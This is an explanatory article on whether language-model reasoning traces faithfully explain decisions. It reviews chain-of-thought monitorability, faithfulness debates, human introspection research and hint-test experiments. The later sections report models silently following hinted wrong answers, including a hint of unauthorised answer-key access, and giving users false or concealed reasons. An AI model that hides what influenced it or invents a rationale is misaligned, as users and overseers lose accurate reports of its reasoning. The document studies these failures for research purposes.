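# Reasoning traces and inner speech as explanations of an agent's decisions

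## What reasoning traces and inner speech are

A reasoning trace is the text a language model produces between receiving a request and giving its answer. Software agents and some robots run on language models, and they produce a trace before actions such as booking a flight or answering a diner's question. Researchers call the trace a chain of thought when it consists of successive steps in ordinary language. Reasoning models are language models trained specifically to generate a long trace before they answer. Early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

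People who see a trace tend to take it as an explanation of the decision that follows. This raises two questions, which can have different answers: whether the trace reflects what produced the decision, and whether it helps a person understand, predict or check that decision.

### How a model produces a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens as input and computes how probable each possible next token is, and a sampling step picks one. The software adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

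$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's request, $M$ is the model, $S_k$ is the sequence after $k$ steps, and $\oplus$ means attaching the new token at the end. The same loop produces both the trace and the answer. By the time the model reaches the answer, the whole trace is part of its input, and this is how a trace can change the answer.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Someone in that position would put intermediate results on the board. But they might also do several sums in their head and write down only the last, or use abbreviations that a visitor would misread. (Real systems do keep a store of intermediate results between steps, the key-value cache, to save time. It holds only what the model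 would compute again from the same tokens, so it adds no information to what is on the board.)

A program can use a text that doesn't record its computation, as the Catalan numbers show. These numbers, which turn up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each one depends on all the earlier ones. To get 42, a program computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1, so changing an earlier number would change the result. But the sequence doesn't show the multiplications, and a reader who had only the sequence could guess at the rule but not be sure of it. Levy and colleagues add that a program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. The sequence would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well for the program but mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value.

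This argument shows that language models could use private codes of this kind, but there is a reason to expect that they mostly don't. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that models first learn from enormous amounts of human text, and so tend to use words in a trace roughly as people use them. They also give an architectural reason why the trace must sometimes be part of the model's computation. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process their input through a stack of layers, from lower to upper. A result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model outputs it as a token and takes it in again, so a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. On an easy question, the model may not need a trace, and any it generates comes from a learned tendency to write one.

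*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) provides good, direct evidence that a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. It studied smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. The parts of these models that generate the answer drew consistently on the trace, and small changes to a model's internal activity over the trace could flip the final answer. These results don't show whether the answer depends on the trace for the reasons a person would find in it.

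Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, without directly rewarding or penalizing the trace. This doesn't require the trace to be complete or even readable. Korbak and colleagues expect that much more training of this sort could make traces drift away from legible English. They accept that today's traces are incomplete but think they are still informative enough to be worth monitoring, whereas Levy and colleagues conclude that nobody should read a trace as a faithful explanation. Settling this disagreement requires experiments on particular models and tasks, because the architecture allows for both informative and misleading traces.

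### Four kinds of text

People use "the agent's reasoning" to mean at least four kinds of text, which differ in when they are produced and who they are for. An invented example illustrates all four. A company uses a software agent to process travel expenses. The policy allows £180 a night for hotels, or £220 in London. Any claim above the limit needs a manager's approval. An employee claims £412 for two nights, with a receipt showing an address in Reading. The agent sends the claim to the manager.

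| Kind of text | Where it comes from | In the expenses case |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The model generates it before the decision, and it feeds into later steps | "Two nights, 412. Limit 180, so 360, over by 52. Wait, London is 220, that makes 440, fine. But the receipt has Reading. Not London. So 360. Over, needs manager." |
| Control trace | The model generates it to route or hold back its next step | "Over limit. Route: manager." |
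| Summary of the trace | A model condenses the raw trace for a reader | "The claim is £52 over the limit for two nights outside London, so it goes to a manager." |
| Post-hoc explanation | A model composes it for a reader after the decision | "Your claim needs approval because it exceeds our hotel limit. We apply the limit to everyone so that spending stays fair across teams." |

Suppose the employee did stay in London, and the receipt showed the address of the hotel chain's head office. The raw trace would show exactly where the agent went wrong. The summary contains a hint ("outside London"), and the other two texts contain none. The post-hoc explanation also adds a remark about fairness. Fairness may well be why the company has the rule, but it played no visible part in what the agent did.

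When robotics researchers speak of a machine's "inner speech", they often mean the control trace, which is internal text that steers the agent and does not address the user. Outer speech is the text that does address the user, including any explanation. *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction* (Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues, 2026) presents JANUS, a robot architecture in which the inner speech has to end in one of four signals: proceed, clarify, switch domain or reject.

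Studies obtain these texts in different ways, which affects what a comparison means. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) took raw traces from DeepSeek R1 and had GPT-4o-mini write the summaries and post-hoc explanations. They asked for summaries of the key events and outcomes in under 100 words. For the explanations, they gave GPT-4o-mini the problem, R1's trace and R1's answer, told it that it had answered correctly, and asked it to explain the reasoning behind "its" answer. The explaining model therefore had the trace but had not made the decision. Many post-hoc explanations come from the model that made the decision, and some are written without access to any trace.

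The labels describe origin and purpose and don't guarantee accuracy. A post-hoc explanation can be correct, and a raw trace can effectively be a post-hoc explanation if the computation has in effect fixed the answer before the trace begins.

### Inner speech in people

The analogy with human inner speech goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) defines inner speech as "the subjective experience of language in the absence of overt and audible ...". The engineering sense of the term keeps only a claim about form, so it can be applied without settling whether machines have experiences.

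Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speech*, argued that inner speech develops out of ordinary conversation. Young children first talk with others, then talk aloud to themselves while they play or work on something (psychologists call this private speech), and eventually talk to themselves silently. On Vygotsky's account, this speech gets shorter between roughly three and seven, as children increasingly drop the subject of the sentence and the words that go with it, and keep the predicate. A child working on a jigsaw says "Fits" without naming the piece, because the child can see which piece it is and isn't telling anyone else.

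Fernyhough (2004), in *Alien voices and inner dialogue*, proposed a model with four levels: external dialogue, private speech, expanded inner speech and condensed inner speech. Expanded inner speech keeps the full sentences and the give-and-take of a conversation, while in condensed inner speech a word or phrase stands for a whole thought. Fernyhough developed the model to explain why some people hear voices. In the model, people can move between levels in both directions, so they can expand a condensed thought back into full inner sentences or speech aloud.

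Condensed speech can be hard for an outsider to understand because it leaves out information that the speaker already has and the outsider may lack. "Over limit. Route: manager." is clear to someone who has the claim and the policy open, but it is almost useless to the employee because it omits which limit was exceeded and by how much. Giving the reader the context easily fixes this kind of obscurity.

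The parallel with people fails in two ways, though. First, a person who expands a condensed thought already knows what was left out, but a second model that expands a control trace into a friendly paragraph may have only the trace, in which case it will fill the gaps with whatever sounds likely. Second, the long raw traces of reasoning models look more like expanded inner speech, with full sentences, objections and changes of mind. If those traces mislead, it is less because words are missing than because the words may not contribute to the reasoning in the way they appear to, as with the Catalan numbers shifted by ten. Supplying context would not correct that.

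### Faithfulness, plausibility, groundedness and usefulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard starting point for judging explanations of language models. It distinguishes two properties that earlier work had often treated as one: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's decision, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge acts on it with confidence.

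Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's internal process, since if they already understood that process they would not need the explanation. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility, even if a study calls it faithfulness. Scoring an explanation against a correct answer supplied by people doesn't test faithfulness either, because a model can reach a wrong answer, and a faithful explanation would then have to reflect the wrong reasoning.

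Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where it doesn't match the model's process, and many papers had done this for one method after another. They want researchers to measure instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of the input space, and ask whether that is enough for the purpose.

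A text is grounded to the degree that the documents, database records or other material available to the system support its claims. One can check this by comparing the text with that material, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

Usefulness is the improvement that an explanation brings to a particular reader on a particular task. The reader has to be part of the definition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes explanation for ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis, from explanation for theorists who want to know how the system works, and a text that serves the patient may be of no value to the theorist. Researchers measure usefulness in several ways:

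- Simulatability is how well a reader can predict what the system will do on a given input.
- Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right. An explanation can damage it by raising confidence alone.
- Monitorability is how well an overseer, human or machine, can detect a property of the agent's behaviour from its trace, for instance an intention to cheat on a test.

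Jacovi and Goldberg hold that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness either.

### Three meanings of "faithfulness"

Many studies use the word "faithfulness" for something other than accuracy about the computation. The "faithfulness constraint" in JANUS requires groundedness, meaning that the retrieved evidence or the robot's working memory must support each claim in its answer, except safe statements such as an admission of uncertainty. Bhambri and colleagues asked participants to rate the "faithfulness" of traces on two statements, one about consistency with the facts in the context and the other reading "There were no major gaps or missing reasoning steps in the reasoning". The participants saw a question, an answer and a trace but had no access to the model, so their ratings measure how grounded and complete the traces appeared. Some definitions combine several meanings.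 For example, *ReFIne* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, counts a trace as faithful if it reflects the actual process, states every condition and piece of information that influenced the solution, and builds later steps on what it has stated.

An explanation of a single decision can be accurate in one sense but not in another. Imagine that the expenses agent misreads £412 as £472, includes the wrong figure in its trace, and sends the claim to the manager because of it. The trace accurately reports the computation and reads smoothly, but its figure doesn't match the receipt. Now imagine that the agent reads the receipt correctly but sends the claim to the manager because the employee has already filed three claims that month, and that its explanation mentions only the hotel limit. This explanation is consistent with the receipt and the policy and has no gap that a reader would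 notice, but it misreports the computation. Comparing each text with the receipt would expose the misread figure but not the hidden reason. Finding that reason would take an experiment on the agent, such as deleting the three earlier claims and running it again to see whether the decision changes.

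## Why faithfulness and usefulness come apart

An explanation can name the wrong cause of a decision and still help a reader predict the decision, if the wrong cause usually occurs with the right one. It can also name the right cause in a form the reader can't use. An example with invented numbers shows both.

### A booking assistant

A restaurant uses a software assistant to handle booking requests. Out of 100 requests, the assistant asks for clarification on the 40 that lack a date and answers the other 60. Large parties often write before agreeing on a day, so 35 of the 40 undated requests are group bookings, compared with 5 of the 60 dated ones. A reader sees each request without its trace and predicts whether the assistant will ask or answer.

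A reader with no explanation who always guesses "it answers" is right for 60 of the 100 requests. Suppose the reader instead gets a false explanation, "I ask about group bookings". The reader then predicts a question for all 40 group bookings, which is right 35 times, and an answer for the other 60 requests, which is right 55 times. That makes 90 correct predictions.

The restaurant then changes its form so that every request has a date. The assistant now answers all 100 requests, but the reader still expects it to ask a question for each of the 40 group bookings, so only 60 of the reader's predictions are right.

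The assistant's control trace, "CLARIFY: date", shows the true cause. An engineer who knows the code can tell that the assistant asks for clarification when the date is missing, and predicts every case correctly before and after the change. A lay reader who can't decode the trace learns nothing and goes back to guessing that the assistant will answer.

| What the reader has | Correct on the original requests | Correct once every request has a date |
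|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 100 |
| "I ask about group bookings" | 90 | 60 |
| "CLARIFY: date", with knowledge of the code | 100 | 100 |
| "CLARIFY: date", without knowledge of the code | 60 | 100 |

The readers who always guess "it answers" scored 100 by luck, because the change made their guess correct. If the form had instead lost its date field, the assistant would ask every time, and these readers would score 0. The reader with the false explanation would score 40, and the engineer would still score 100.

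The 30 extra correct predictions make the false explanation useful for some purposes. A manager who only wants to know how many questions to expect next week, from the same mix of customers, could rely on it with little loss. But it might lead a manager who wants fewer questions to send all group bookings to a member of staff, when a compulsory date field would have solved the problem. Scoring predictions on familiar cases doesn't reveal this difference, which is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg don't accept users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. Researchers who measure simulatability therefore have to choose which cases to test readers on.

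The faithful code is much easier to fix than the claim "I ask about group bookings." Rewriting the code as "I ask when the date is missing" would raise the lay reader's score to the engineer's. Rewording the claim would help only if the new wording gave a different cause.

### Whether a chain of thought is necessary or sufficient

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They set three conditions for a faithful chain:

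- The steps must be sound by the standards of the subject, such as logic or law.
- The answer must causally depend on the steps. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- The chain must disclose all the relevant causes, though it need not match the internal computation piece by piece.

The soundness condition is hard to reconcile with Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a faithful account of bad reasoning has to reflect the flaws in that reasoning. The conditions about causes provide a better argument against sufficiency.

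Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is 13 and the perimeter is 30. If someone adds a false hint to the prompt that the sides add up to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The earlier steps are all correct, and some may have contributed to the answer, but the chain omits the cause of the mistake. They therefore distinguish a causal chain, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one, which also omits nothing relevant. In another example, a model writes that the third side is 16, then uses 13 in the sum without correcting itself. Following the written steps would give 33, so something outside the chain must have produced the model's answer of 30.

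Barez and colleagues also offer an explanation of why this happens. A Transformer does many things in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences. When asked for the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall the answer, calculate it, and match the question to similar ones from training. A chain that describes one of these routes leaves out the others. They describe a case in which deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" leaves the answer unchanged, and conclude that the model was not relying on it. This doesn't follow if the routes run in parallel, as they propose, because the step may have contributed to the original answer and another route may have produced the same answer without it. They also acknowledge that much of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from smaller models and may not fully apply to larger ones.

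The argument targets the common practice of treating a chain of thought as a way to interpret the model. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did this, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. They illustrate their worry about autonomous systems with an imagined self-driving car. Its vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, and the chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead", so engineers who believe it will look for the wrong fault.

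It is easier to show that reasoning chains are not necessary, because researchers have learned about the internal states of systems that produce none. Chalmers describes a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell whether a given square held a black or white tile. When they altered the activity as if the tile had changed colour, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represented the board and used that representation to choose moves.

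Probes also have drawbacks, because researchers need to train a separate one for each statement they want to test and know which statements are true in the training examples. A chain of thought is written in sentences that people can already read, and it may include goals and probabilities as well as facts, which is why Chalmers calls it "pre-interpreted". Full sentences matter because a list of active concepts is too ambiguous. For example, a method that detected only the concept "date" inside the booking assistant would not show whether the date was present or missing.

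Chalmers holds that thinking aloud reveals a system's reasoning when the elements of the spoken or written chain accurately reflect elements of the internal process. People often meet this condition, but not always. Chains of thought can fail it by being false or by omitting important beliefs and goals. The method also applies only to systems that actually reason through a chain. Suppose the booking assistant decides with one line of ordinary code, "if the date is empty, ask", and a language model added later writes its explanations. Those explanations don't affect the decision, and the language model could easily produce "I ask about group bookings" because most of the cases it is given fit that description.

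### When an unfaithful explanation is still useful

Barez and colleagues discuss the opposing view that a chain of thought can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still check the textbook argument against the patient's symptoms and test results. Barez and colleagues reply that such explanations can lead to too much trust and hide systematic biases.

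Both claims are correct, because the doctor can use the text in two ways. One is as an argument for the diagnosis, which is sound if the medicine is right, however the model reached the diagnosis. Anyone can check the triangle answer in the same way, by adding 5, 12 and 13 to get 30. The other is as a report of how the model works. That report is false, and it would mislead a doctor who used it to judge how the model will do on an unusual patient. A model that copies from similar cases may fail when there are none, however good its textbook arguments have been.

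The usefulness of an unfaithful argument depends on whether the reader can check it independently. A self-driving car's explanation that there are "no obstacles ahead" doesn't help a passenger who can't see the road. An argument can also be valid but selective. For example, an argument for a diagnosis might cite the symptoms that fit and leave out one that doesn't, and a doctor would need the patient's full record to notice the omission.

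### How much an explanation can leave out

People who defend reading chains of thought reply that no explanation lists every influence. Someone explaining why they took a job might mention the salary and the commute but leave out the good weather on the day of the interview, which they may not have noticed. That omission doesn't make what they said about the salary worthless. By this standard, a chain of thought should not count as unfaithful just because it omits one thing that affected the answer.

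The defenders also object to what many experiments measure. Comparing a chain with the model's real reasoning requires knowing that reasoning, and for nearly all tasks nobody does. Researchers can test instead whether the answer depends on anything besides the chain. But on an easy question, the chain and the answer may both come from a calculation the model finished before writing anything. The chain could then be accurate even though changing it would not change the answer. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia and overwrites its chain with an argument for Sydney. A model that still answers "Canberra" has ignored the chain, but that is a poor reason to call it unfaithful. Dependence on the chain isn't enough for faithfulness either, since the words could be a private code, as with the shifted Catalan numbers.

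Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, draw a related distinction between unfaithfulness and incompleteness. They argue that turning a distributed computation into a linear narrative inevitably loses information, and that a common test wrongly counts this loss as falsehood. The test adds a hint to the prompt and labels a chain unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the chain doesn't mention it. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed this test were faithful by other measures. They also found that a hint the chain never mentions can still change the answer through the chain, presumably by affecting, for example, which steps the model writes. The steps then contribute to the answer, but a reader can't see why the model chose them.

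This reply works well against anyone who demands a complete list of causes. It doesn't defend "I ask about group bookings", which names a factor that made no difference. It also doesn't excuse every omission. In the triangle example, leaving out the hint hides the only thing that would have warned the reader about the answer. A reasonable test is whether the omission would cause a reader to make a mistake on the task. Barez and colleagues nearly accept this when they allow that an incomplete chain can give enough insight for a particular task. So the two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and they disagree mostly about how much to trust a chain that nobody has tested.

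### How people explain their own choices

People also give reasons for their decisions that were not the real ones. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence of this from other psychologists' work and ran several small studies. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

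In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier showed some people a useless hint first, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

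Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, using theories picked up from their culture or from experience. On this account, people say they like a pair of stockings for its weave rather than its position on a table because weave is a more plausible reason. If this is right, outsiders who hold the same theories should give much the same explanations.

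Nisbett and his colleague Bellows tested this by having participants read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who saw no file, predicted these effects from a one-line description of each detail. The two groups' answers correlated between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports were accurate, correlating 0.94 with the measured effects, but the other group's predictions were just as accurate, at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports correlated with the measured effects at −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11.

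Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is not evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than the report of an outsider who has only a general description of the situation. The same comparison would be valuable for language models. If a second model that sees only the requests and the decisions can write an equally accurate explanation, the first model's explanation is not evidence of privileged access to its own computation. The explanation may still be useful to someone who doesn't have time to study the decisions.

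Barez and colleagues describe a close parallel from an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it gave the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. A person guessing how the model did it would probably have given the same description. The model produced this explanation after answering, so the case doesn't by itself show that traces written before an answer have the same fault.

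The human studies don't show that people are always wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected errors, though they were bad at predicting which influences would matter. They also say that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that the reasons people gave may sometimes have mattered more than the influence under study. They expect accurate reports when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. Critics later reanalysed the job-applicant data and found signs that participants had some access to their own reasoning.

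More recent evidence is more favourable to people's accounts of their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, as when choosing a home to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used a computational model to infer each person's method from their choices and compared it with the report. Accuracy varied a good deal, but many participants were highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. The attributes in such choices are in plain view and are obvious reasons for choosing, so Nisbett and Wilson would also expect reports to be more accurate here.

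### Thinking aloud and giving reasons

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that many of the errors Nisbett and Wilson had reported three years earlier came from the questions people were asked. In their model, people can report what they are currently attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. They can't report steps that never entered short-term memory, such as those involved in recognising a face or using a skill that has become automatic with practice. When an experimenter asks about something a person never attended to, the person has to infer an answer. People are also more likely to theorise when they are asked a general question afterwards, such as "How did you do these tasks?"

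Someone who thinks aloud while working only has to put into words what is already in mind. Ericsson and Simon predict that this may slow a person down but won't change the course of their thinking. A study by the psychologist Karpf supports this prediction. Forty people thought aloud while working out which feature separated pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took around 50% longer.

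Asking people for reasons can change how well they solve a problem. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Gagné and Smith asked some people to state a reason for each move while they practised with two to five disks. They found more efficient solutions and did much better on a later six-disk puzzle. In a follow-up, people made fewer moves even when they gave their reasons silently, with no difference in solution time. The request apparently made them plan more, so their reasons described a different process from the one they would have used without it.

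Ericsson and Simon also note that in Maier's experiment, the people who failed to mention the swinging cord described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step did mention the cord. This fits their view that people leave out whatever passes too quickly to hold in memory. It doesn't explain why people credited the useless hint. That looks more like inference from what seems plausible. Nor does it show that reports after the event are reliable, since later experimenters found substantial forgetting or fabrication in such reports on every task they tried.

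If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a "yes" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of X while the person is working, because the question supplies the answer. A "yes" from the booking assistant is weak evidence for the same reason if a user asks it, "Did you ask because it was a group booking?"

A raw trace can be compared to thinking aloud, and a post-hoc explanation to an answer to "why did you do that?" The comparison gives some reason to prefer text from before the decision, but Ericsson and Simon's grounds for trusting speech don't transfer to language models. They assume that the contents of a person's short-term memory are there whether or not the person speaks. A language model's trace feeds into its answer, so an instruction to think step by step can change that answer, whereas thinking aloud only slowed Karpf's participants down. If an assistant normally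 decides without a trace, its developer can't learn how it does so just by turning the trace on, because the trace will at best describe how the assistant decides when it writes one.

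## Experiments on whether a trace reflects the decision

Researchers can't compare a trace directly with the model's real reasoning, so they test it indirectly. They add a hint to the prompt and check whether it appears in the trace, edit the trace and check whether the answer changes, or examine and alter the model's internal activity. None of these experiments measures whether a person who reads the trace understands the decision.

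### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a cue that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they infer that the cue caused the switch and look for a mention of it in the trace. This gives a rate:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option where the trace mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

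Suppose a model answers 200 questions and switches to the hinted option on 50 of them. If it mentions the hint in 20 of those 50 traces, the rate of mention is 40%. The rate excludes the other 150 questions because there was no influence to report. But some switches may be due to chance. If 8 of the 50 would have happened without the hint, and none of those 8 traces mention it, the rate among switches the hint caused is 20 out of 42, or about 48%.

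Hint tests go back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), which used prompts whose worked examples favoured a particular answer. According to the summary in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the models gave answers that fitted the bias, but their chains of thought justified those answers in other ways and never mentioned the biasing examples.

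In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models instead of ordinary language models, using six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so length is not a sign that a trace is complete. When Anthropic's researchers trained a model further to exploit hints more, it mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

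These rates are low but may be higher than those of models without such training. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other language models, across several types of cue.

Young repeated the Anthropic design on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has harder, graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to that option in 10,276 cases, not counting a sixth hint type that only reordered the options. Young used two classifiers to decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint. One was Claude Sonnet 4. The other searched for keywords and passed any trace without a match to a panel of three language models.

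| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question mark this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
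| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size had little to do with the rate, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young thinks training matters more, which is plausible, but the study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the cause.

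DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice the rate Anthropic had found. Young's suggested reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and different criteria for counting a mention. Another possible reason is that all of Young's hints were wrong. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a model is more likely to mention a hint that conflicts with its own working, tests with misleading hints will overstate how often it reports influences in general.

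### What counts as a mention

Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases. The acknowledgement rate is 74.4% with keyword rules alone, 82.6% with the rules and the panel, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 alone. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the last two rates differ by 30.6 percentage points.

The classifiers give different results because they apply different standards. Suppose a model writes, "The professor says C. Checking the dates, C fits best." A keyword rule counts this as a mention of the hint. Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the trace relies on it to reach the answer. The example could fail that test because it gives the dates as the reason. The difference is largest for the professor hint, which ranks as the most acknowledged of the five hints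 under one classifier and the second least under the other, with agreement between the two barely above chance.

The stricter standard is better for finding out why the model chose C. The model switched to C only after the hint appeared, so a trace that mentions the professor in passing and gives the dates as the reason is misleading about the cause. The looser standard makes sense for someone who only wants to find cases to examine more closely.

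The figures only partly support Young's claim that the ranking of models is stable across classifiers even though absolute rates are unreliable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 by keywords and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rises from ninth to third. The extremes are more stable, since DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is first or second under both classifiers and Seed-1.6-Flash is last under both. Young compared the classifiers with each other but not with cases labelled by people, so the data don't show which is closest to a careful human reading.

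*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that models mention hints much more often when they are allowed to write more text. Some omissions may therefore be due to the length limit.

### Thinking text and the visible answer

A reasoning model can mention an influence in its trace (its inner speech, often called thinking text) but omit it from its visible answer (its outer speech). In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how often this happens, using much the same data as before. Young took 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, and searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

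| Where the hint-related words appear | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who reads only the answers would miss the hint in about two thirds of these cases, but would miss it in only about one in eight if they also read the traces. When an answer mentions the hint, the trace nearly always does too.

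Models differ widely in how often they mention the hint in the trace but not in the answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used hint-related words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. The share of cases with a mention only in the trace was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale also had the two highest acknowledgement rates in *Lie to Me*, where Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. So a model's inner speech can be unusually informative even when its outer speech tells the reader almost nothing, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

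One question, about the percentage of Americans who consider uncensored media very important, came with a hint that unauthorised access to the answer key had revealed B. GPT-OSS-120B repeated this in its trace, concluded that it should answer B, and gave the user only the letter. DeepSeek-R1 also chose B, but told the user that it had taken the answer from the hint about unauthorised access, so only its user could see that the answer wasn't based on knowledge of the subject.

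Some answers give a false reason, rather than leaving the reason out as a bare letter does. In a medical question about diabetic patients with catheters, the hint pointed to an option that contradicted standard knowledge. Step-3.5-Flash's trace noted the contradiction, but the model chose the option anyway and told the user that it was correct according to "the provided answer key". The user would not learn that the hint described the key as obtained without authorisation. DeepSeek-R1's trace gave a medical reason for a different option, but its answer defended the hinted one with an argument that appeared nowhere in the trace: diabetic patients produce more urine, which dilutes the minerals that build up on a catheter. The user would get a detailed explanation of a choice that the model had made for another reason, even though DeepSeek-R1 was among the most open models about hints overall.

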